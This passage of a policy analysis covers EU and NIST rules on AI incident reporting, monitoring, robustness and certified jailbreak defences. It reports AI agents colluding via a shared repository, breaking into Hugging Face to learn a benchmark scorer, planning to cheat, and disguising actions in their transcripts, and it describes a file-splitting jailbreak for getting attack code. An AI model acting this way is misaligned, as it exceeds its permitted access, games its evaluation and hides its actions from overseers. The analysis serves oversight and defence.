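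The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company notes anything it doesn't know yet. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A final report is due within 60 days of that point.

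Signatories must include a root-cause analysis in the final report. It covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". For a jailbreak, this means explaining how the attacker got past each safeguard. Signatories must also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses.

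The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice states in a recital that companies can't collect all of this afterwards, because the information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of the harm. Companies should therefore have processes for keeping the relevant information before anything goes wrong. The same recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years.

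The Code is unclear about whether Signatories have agreed to report every serious cybersecurity breach. It has a separate category for these breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, and the Act's definition of a serious incident has no such category. On a strict reading, the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms. The broader reading, that Signatories have agreed to report every serious breach, fits the Code's purpose better because the strict one would exclude some thefts of model weights.

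### Monitoring and outside testers

Measure 3.5 requires Signatories to monitor a model from its release until they retire it. They must consider methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding vulnerabilities, and searches of public forums and known malware. They can also analyse logs while protecting privacy, and check a model's hidden reasoning for signs of trouble. A Signatory that offers its own chatbot must also monitor the model in it.

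The Code doesn't specify how much traffic to examine or how quickly. A Signatory could argue that reading user complaints once a month is "appropriate" monitoring, but that would be hard to defend for a model whose safety depends on closing attackers' accounts within hours.

Outside researchers can find weaknesses that monitoring misses. Signatories must give some of them free access to the model, publish the criteria for choosing them, and let them see the model's chains of thought where available. Signatories may not train on the researchers' prompts or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise, a Signatory could train its model to refuse the exact prompts in an outside test, and rerunning the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they were.

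The ban on retaliation covers legal threats and technical measures, such as closing an account. It applies as long as the researchers:

- don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- don't deliberately access confidential user data in breach of EU law
- don't deliberately endanger public safety
- don't use their findings as a threat
- follow the company's disclosure procedure

The protection covers "independent external evaluators", and the surrounding text is about people the company has given access to. A customer who reports a jailbreak they found by chance may not count as one. Companies would learn more about their safeguards if they extended the protection to anyone who reported a weakness responsibly.

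### A jailbreak under all three documents

A hypothetical Signatory offers a coding model through an API. On 1 March an outside evaluator reports that the model will write working attack code if a user splits the request across several harmless-looking files. The input filter checks each file separately and finds nothing wrong. Nobody appears to have used the method to cause harm.

If the company follows the Profile, it records the finding, checks it against its deactivation criteria and fixes the filter. The Act doesn't require an incident report, because there has been no serious incident, but the company still has to assess and mitigate the risk under Article 55(1)(b). The Code requires it to consider whether the finding undermines its reasons for releasing the model and, if so, to update its Model Report. The evaluator must normally wait 30 business days before publishing, which gives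 the company a strong reason to finish the fix in that time.

It is debatable whether the finding is a near miss under the Code. A successful test shows that harm was possible, but nobody had tried to cause any. If the logs showed that a criminal had obtained the code and failed to break into a company with it, that would clearly be a near miss. The Code does not require a separate report to the AI Office in either case.

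On 12 March, before the developer has finished its fix, criminals use the same method to break into a retailer's network and steal customer records. The retailer's investigators trace the code to the model and inform the developer on 20 March. The first report is due by 25 March. If the incident is still unresolved, the developer must send an update by 22 April. If the developer resolves it on 5 May, the final report is due by 4 July.

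| Document | After the evaluator's report on 1 March | After the developer learns of the breach on 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| Profile (voluntary) | Record the finding, check the deactivation criteria, fix the filter | Escalate, follow the response plan, inform those affected, carry out a post-mortem |
| Act | Assess and mitigate the risk | Report without undue delay if the breach is a serious incident |
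| Code | Reconsider the reasons for release, protect the evaluator | Report within five days, send updates, explain the root cause |

The root-cause analysis would have to explain that the filter checked each file separately. It should also mention the evaluator's warning, since the company knew about the weakness 11 days before the attack. Without the attack, the AI Office might not have learned of the warning unless the company had updated its Model Report.

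The company then needs new tests, because repeating the original prompt would only show that the new filter blocks it. The testers should also vary the number of files, use other programming languages and spread the request over several messages. They should check related models and make sure the filter doesn't block ordinary programming projects with many files.

The Code makes this step part of the risk assessment. The company must take account of what it learned from incidents when it estimates systemic risk, and monitoring results can require it to widen its tests or redo the whole assessment. A reassessment might show that the earlier red team never tried splitting a request, so its low attack success rate did not reflect such attacks.

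### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the break-in for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular vulnerability and retrieve data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. On 8 July some of them started using the repository as a message board.

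By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, although early news reports said they were trying to steal the answers to the benchmark.

The agents had worked out within hours how to generate the flags, but their written reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

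The explanation of the agents' motive later changed, which is a good reason to separate the first report from the root-cause analysis, as the Code does. A company that acted only on the early explanation might have protected the answers better but left the agents with the same reason to attack the scorer.

The agents also researched how to alter their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had disguised actions as something else, all on a small scale. Incident reports rely on such records, so developers need to keep logs where the agents can't change them.

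The investigation was independent but limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free API credits. They had to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts by relying heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

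Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore leaves out the company's planned fixes and a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI promised tighter safeguards, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but this investigation can't show whether they work. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved only after the company has adopted corrective measures, so the AI Office would need evidence about the fixes as well as the cause.

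### The European response

OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office and the public, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They argue that the Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones.

Anthropic had also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Euronews report. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

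Commissioner Virkkunen spoke about the requests on 9 and 14 October without naming the companies. She said the AI Office had asked providers of the most advanced models about security, including whether their models run in environments they can't escape from. The Hugging Face case involved no outside attacker, so a developer can answer this question properly only if it has tested its containment against the model itself.

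A later incident at OpenAI, known as RubyGems, shows how uncertain the reporting duty is. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

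### Whether the rules cover internal testing

Constantin cites lawyers who argue that the Act doesn't cover testing because it exempts research. OpenAI's technical report gives this argument some support. It describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. If a model never goes on the market, it may have no "provider" to whom Article 55 can apply.

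There are good arguments on the other side. Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, covers risks from "the development" of a model, and the reporting duty in point (c) isn't limited to released models. Some of the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes as a flagship model. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI was its provider, and testing it further wouldn't obviously count as research before release.

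The Code supports the broader view. OpenAI has signed it, and Commitment 9 applies to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which a recital defines to include development before release. The Code already covered much of what went wrong. It lists a tendency to collude with other AI models as a possible source of systemic risk, and its examples of safety mitigations include defences against a model that subverts its other safeguards. But the Code can't extend the Act, so if the exemption covers a particular test, the AI Office could only try to persuade a Signatory to keep its promise.

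The voluntary Profile covers this case more easily because NIST's definition of an incident includes harm from development. The Profile's actions on deactivation and near misses also don't depend on release. The more recent practices from NIST, NSA and CISA fit even better because they were written for incidents of this kind. Neither document requires a company to inform a regulator.

A better trigger for incident reports than market placement would be whether the model's actions had effects outside the developer's own systems, whatever the developer planned to do with the model. Market placement is a reasonable trigger for most product rules because a faulty product usually can't hurt the public before it is sold, but an AI agent with network access can do so before release.

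### Failures that cause no harm

A reporting duty that depends on harm also starts late. In the Hugging Face case, the isolation between the agents failed on 8 July, three days before the attack. If OpenAI had noticed the message board on 9 July and shut it down, there would have been no harm and no clear duty to report, even though a safeguard had failed for dozens of agents. Other developers with shared software repositories could have learned just as much from that failure.

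METR has called for companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all major AI companies. A single company's records would show only some of these.

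The main objection is that reporting every near miss would overwhelm a small regulator and might discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that runs a million jailbreak attempts doesn't need to report each success to the AI Office. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine cases from safety-critical industries to help US policymakers make choices such as where to set thresholds for mandatory reporting and when to use voluntary channels.

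A narrow rule could avoid most of the extra work. Developers could report when a model leaves its test environment, gains access it wasn't given or tampers with its logs, even if no harm follows. They could report successful jailbreaks from planned tests in a periodic summary instead. The AI Office would still depend on developers to notice these events, so it would need to ask how they check that their agents are isolated.

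## What remains of robustness to ordinary input changes?

A model can also fail when nobody attacks it and every safeguard works. For example, a tax chatbot might tell one customer the right due date for a return, but give the wrong date to another who asks the same question with two typing errors. The three documents hardly deal with this everyday sense of robustness. Formal guarantees remain in a few narrow areas, and work on a separate European standard for robustness began only in August 2026.

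### Attacks and ordinary variation

A model can resist attacks without performing stably when ordinary inputs vary, or vice versa. One chatbot may refuse every disguised request for help making a weapon but give different advice depending on whether the user writes "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction". Another may answer reliably in ten languages but comply with a harmful request as soon as a user frames it as role-play.

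Ordinary reliability is also easier to measure than robustness to attack, because ordinary users aren't trying to make the chatbot fail and a company can draw a random sample of their questions. If a bank takes 2,000 random questions from its logs and its chatbot answers 94% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 95%. The result holds until the questions change, for instance because the bank launches a new product. An attacker undermines any statistical bound by looking for the worst input and learning from each failure.

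Rewording and typing errors usually leave the right answer unchanged, so a tester can compare results on each question with results on its altered version. Translation can change the right answer, because someone who asks about inheritance law in Portuguese may live in Brazil or Portugal, whose laws differ. Questions from a new domain have no matching originals, so the tester can compare only overall scores.

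### How much the wording matters

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found very large effects of prompt wording and formatting in older models. In 2024 Sclar and co-workers changed only the formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. For the open model Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and the worst scored 9%. A larger experiment, with 20 models and 39 tasks, showed that paraphrasing the prompts also changed the models' ranking, so a company that picks the top model on a leaderboard may be picking the one that happens to suit the leaderboard's phrasing.

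More recent tests show smaller effects, but they use different models and different input changes, so the figures don't show whether robustness has improved. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) compares the accuracy of two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on original and paraphrased questions from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a hard part. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Mistral had the largest drop, from 84% to about 74% on the easy questions. It scored 75% on the hard questions in their original wording, so paraphrasing the easy questions lowered its accuracy about as much as switching to the hard ones.

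The drop understates how many answers changed, because some paraphrases turned a wrong answer into a right one. If 12 answers in 100 went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right, the score would fall by 10 points although 14 answers had changed. The cause of the drop is also uncertain. A paraphrase may accidentally change a question's meaning, which would make the model look more fragile than it is. Or the original questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case its first score was too high.

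*Brittlebench* (2026) covers larger models and more kinds of change, including typing errors, altered spacing, padding around the prompt, added context and paraphrases. Typing and spacing errors consistently lowered accuracy, by several percentage points even in the largest models tested. At a drop of four points, a service that receives 50,000 misspelled questions a week would give 2,000 more wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models from these errors and from added context, but relatively little from padding. Stronger models released since then may be less affected.

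According to the same paper, a language model that paraphrases a question may also tidy up its language, which could make the question easier. Tests with machine-written paraphrases may therefore miss some of the problems that real people's wording causes.

*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports the variation in a form that a buyer could use. Its method, BenchDrift, keeps every rewording that passes a check for unchanged meaning, then reports the worst and best accuracy across the rewordings alongside the accuracy on the benchmark's own wording. It also traces each result to the change that produced it. A hospital choosing between two models that both score 85% would want to know that one can fall to 80% and the other to 65%. The lowest figure is a pessimistic guide to daily use, though, since real users won't always choose the worst wording.

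### Ordinary reliability in the three documents

In the Profile, NIST warns about prompt sensitivity and about extrapolating from narrow tests, but an organisation can heed both warnings by making modest claims about its system. It doesn't have to test how the system responds to different wordings of the same question.

The Profile covers other languages better, because NIST counts performance gaps between languages as part of the risk of harmful bias. In MS-2.11-002, NIST suggests measuring performance across demographic groups, including the quality of service. A bank whose chatbot answers 92% of English questions correctly but only 78% of Romanian ones would have a clear problem to record. The same reasoning could extend to typing errors, since people who have dyslexia or are writing in a second language may make more of them.

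NIST suggests in MP-4.1-008 re-evaluating risks for new domains and setting up a warning system that detects when earlier assumptions may no longer hold. For example, an insurer might notice that customers have started asking its car-insurance chatbot about vets' bills. NIST tags this action for five risks, including privacy and bias, but not for confabulation. The insurer could follow it by checking for privacy leaks without checking whether the answers about vets' bills are right.

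The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" among ten model tendencies that could be sources of systemic risk. Signatories use the list to identify such risks, so unreliability matters only if it could lead to large-scale harm. An agent that controls part of a power grid and misreads a command because of a typo might pose such a risk. A chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong tax deadline probably wouldn't, because the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

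The Code's glossary includes varied wording as part of good test design. One way to show that an evaluation is sound is to run it several times under different conditions, such as with stronger or weaker prompts. A Signatory might therefore check whether its model's score on dangerous biology depends on the prompt without ever checking whether the model's answers to patients do.

Article 55 doesn't mention ordinary reliability, so there too it matters only as a source of systemic risk.

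### A certified defence against jailbreaks

The Code allows for formal guarantees but doesn't require signatories to offer them. Its examples of safety mitigations include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, but it doesn't specify how much assurance counts as high.

Cohen's smoothing doesn't work directly on text because it adds Gaussian noise (small random amounts) to numbers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that a language model works with a fixed vocabulary of separate tokens, for which Gaussian noise has no clear meaning. A certificate for text therefore has to use another kind of noise.

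SmoothLLM replaces characters at random. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes it as the first defence with a formal certificate against jailbreaks. It works in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the user's prompt and replace a fixed share of the characters in each copy with random ones.
2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote and return an answer that agrees with the result.

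*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the proof. It considers a prompt that consists of a forbidden request and a string of characters that the attacker has added to get past the model's refusals. The proof assumes that the string is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the string change. Let α be the probability that a randomly altered copy doesn't produce a jailbreak. The probability that the defence holds is then

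Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N, so the sum is the chance that at least half of the copies are harmless.

For example, an attacker's string might make up half of a 200-character prompt, and SmoothLLM might replace 10 characters in each copy. If k is 4, the attack fails in every copy where at least 4 of the 10 replacements land in the string. That happens about 83% of the time, ignoring the small chance that a replacement matches the original character. With nine copies, the probability that the majority is harmless is about 99%.

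This figure is the chance of stopping one submission of one attack prompt. SmoothLLM draws new random characters each time, so a prompt that failed once may succeed when the attacker sends it again. If the defence fails 0.9% of the time, an attacker who submits the prompt 100 times has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* argues that the assumption about k is also too strict. It studies GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a readable prompt for the same forbidden request. As more characters changed, their success rates fell exponentially but didn't drop suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters have changed.

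In the example, if ε is 20%, the chance that a copy is harmless may be as low as 67%, and the guarantee for nine copies falls from 99% to about 86%. If ε is 40%, the chance for each copy may be only about 50%, and adding more copies hardly helps.

The new assumption is more realistic, but someone has to estimate ε from existing attacks. A new attack may survive typing errors much better, especially if it relies on a persuasive story that a reader could follow despite a few wrong letters. Cohen's theorem needs no such estimate and covers every perturbation inside the ball. SmoothLLM's certificate holds only for certain types of attack, so it isn't a perturbation guarantee. The certificate also depends on the judge in step 3 and doesn't certify that any answer is correct.

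With nine copies, the model must generate nine answers to every question. The defence also puts typing errors into harmless prompts, and *Brittlebench* found that such surface changes reduced performance the most. A company could pay nine times as much for a chatbot that resists some jailbreaks better but answers ordinary questions worse.

### Certificates for images and filters

Smoothing is better suited to numerical inputs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that take both images and text, and reports certified robustness against recent jailbreak-style attacks. These models write free text, but a judge can sort their answers into two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the certificate then covers the class.

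The obstacle is computing time, because a certificate normally takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. At two seconds per answer, 100,000 samples take more than 55 hours for a single image. The researchers therefore derive scaling laws that relate the certified radius and the accuracy to the number of samples.

Under Cohen's formula, 10,000 samples certify a radius of about 3.2σ and 100 samples certify about 1.5σ, if every sample gets the same label and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error. A tester who can accept a radius about half as large therefore needs only a hundredth of the computing, or a little over three minutes in the same example. That is practical for checking a set of test images before release, but still too slow for a live chatbot.

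A safety filter is another good candidate for certification because it is a classifier, with labels such as "block" and "allow". A developer could certify that no change of up to three characters makes the filter allow a particular dangerous prompt. This would cover small typing errors but give little assurance about rewording, since a paraphrase can keep the meaning and change nearly every character.

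### Standards in preparation

Providers of high-risk systems will need a way to show that they meet the robustness requirement in Article 15, but the European standard for this is behind schedule. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding guide for the interim. The guide cites prEN 18229-2, a draft on accuracy and robustness, as the coming technical reference.

That draft now covers transparency instead. Its entry in *DIN's AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body, still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but the abstract describes transparency requirements. *Portail Qualité's AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 overview from Luxembourg, already lists the draft as "Transparency" and includes no part on accuracy or robustness.

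Accuracy and robustness have become separate projects, which began on 4 August 2026:

| Project | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Begun in August 2026; DIN lists no draft |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Begun in August 2026; DIN lists no draft |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent to CEN members for comment in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks | International draft; voting has closed |

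Article 15 will apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, 16 months after DIN's start date for the robustness project. In that time the drafters have to write the standard, consult on it and get it adopted, and the Commission has to review it. The drafters may be able to reuse text from the old Part 2. Here too, work on attacks is ahead of work on ordinary reliability. *CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18282* (2026), which addresses the security half of Article 15, is already a full draft and covers adversarial examples and data poisoning.

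It is too early to tell whether the robustness standard will contain tests for generative models. *StandICT.eu's AI trustworthiness framework* describes the companion part on accuracy as applying to AI systems in any sector. If the robustness standard is as broad, it would cover a recruitment tool built on a language model, but it may still be too general to help the tool's provider decide which rewordings to test.

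The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 has more concrete methods. It distinguishes unusual inputs within a system's intended domain from inputs outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is in-domain and Austrian German is out-of-domain. The developer can test the recogniser on Austrian speakers so that users know what to expect, without promising to support Austrian German.

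The draft includes the comparison of normal and changed conditions from Part 1, and requires the assessor to set and justify the largest acceptable drop in performance beforehand. An insurer might decide that typing errors may lower its chatbot's accuracy by at most three percentage points. The chatbot would then fail if it answered 88% of the clean questions correctly and 84% of the misspelled ones. Neither the Profile nor the Code calls for such a limit for ordinary errors.

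The draft has no separate method for generative models, but this method could work for them. The answers can vary, as long as someone can mark them as right or wrong. For suitable metrics on language tasks, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 23282, which Portail Qualité still lists as under development. Portail Qualité also lists two projects on generative AI, one about the quality of output data and one about risks, but neither has robustness in its title.

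Other methods in the draft transfer less well. A stability test swaps neighbouring characters and checks whether the output changes, which suits a system that labels reviews as positive or negative but not a text generator. According to the draft, statistical methods for estimating the probability of failure are not "sound", meaning they can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist.

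The draft also requires the organisation to define the system's intended domain of use. An insurer can do that for its claims chatbot, but it would be much harder for a company whose model writes poems, repairs software and explains blood tests.

### Who should test for ordinary variation?

This difficulty is the best argument for leaving ordinary reliability to whoever builds and runs the finished system. No single limit on errors would suit both a poetry generator and a hospital's dosing tool. The system's builder knows the users and can often prevent the problem without changing the model, for example by replacing free text with a form, correcting spelling first or sending unclear questions to a person. The builder also writes the instructions and chooses the prompt format, and these alone can change accuracy.

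The Act largely follows this division: Article 15 covers high-risk systems, and Article 55 covers models with systemic risk. A recital of the Code also limits the safety chapter to models, although Signatories should consider foreseeable features of the surrounding system when they assess systemic risks.

The opposing argument is that the division leaves untested variation to the firms least able to fix the problems it causes. A firm that rents a model through an API can't retrain it. It may have chosen the model for a benchmark score that holds for only one wording, and the developer may replace the model with a new version that responds differently. Firms also duplicate each other's tests. If 500 firms each spend two weeks testing the same model on the same typing errors, they spend nearly 20 years of working time on tests the developer could have run once.

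Some of these firms will carry the full legal duty. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. Article 15 doesn't apply to systems that aren't high-risk, which include many customer-service chatbots, so if the developer doesn't test them for ordinary variation in inputs, perhaps nobody will.

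Both arguments are partly right. Only the system's builder can decide how many errors are acceptable, and a good result on general questions can't replace a test on the builder's own questions. But the model's developer can measure how much accuracy changes with typing errors, paraphrases, formats and major languages without knowing the final use, and can do so most cheaply. A range like BenchDrift's would give builders a much better starting point than a single score.

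Article 53(1)(b) of the Act already requires developers to tell companies that build on a model about its limitations. A known drop of several points in a model's score when users misspell words is plainly such a limitation. The AI Office could ask developers to report it and to measure it again whenever they change the model behind an API.
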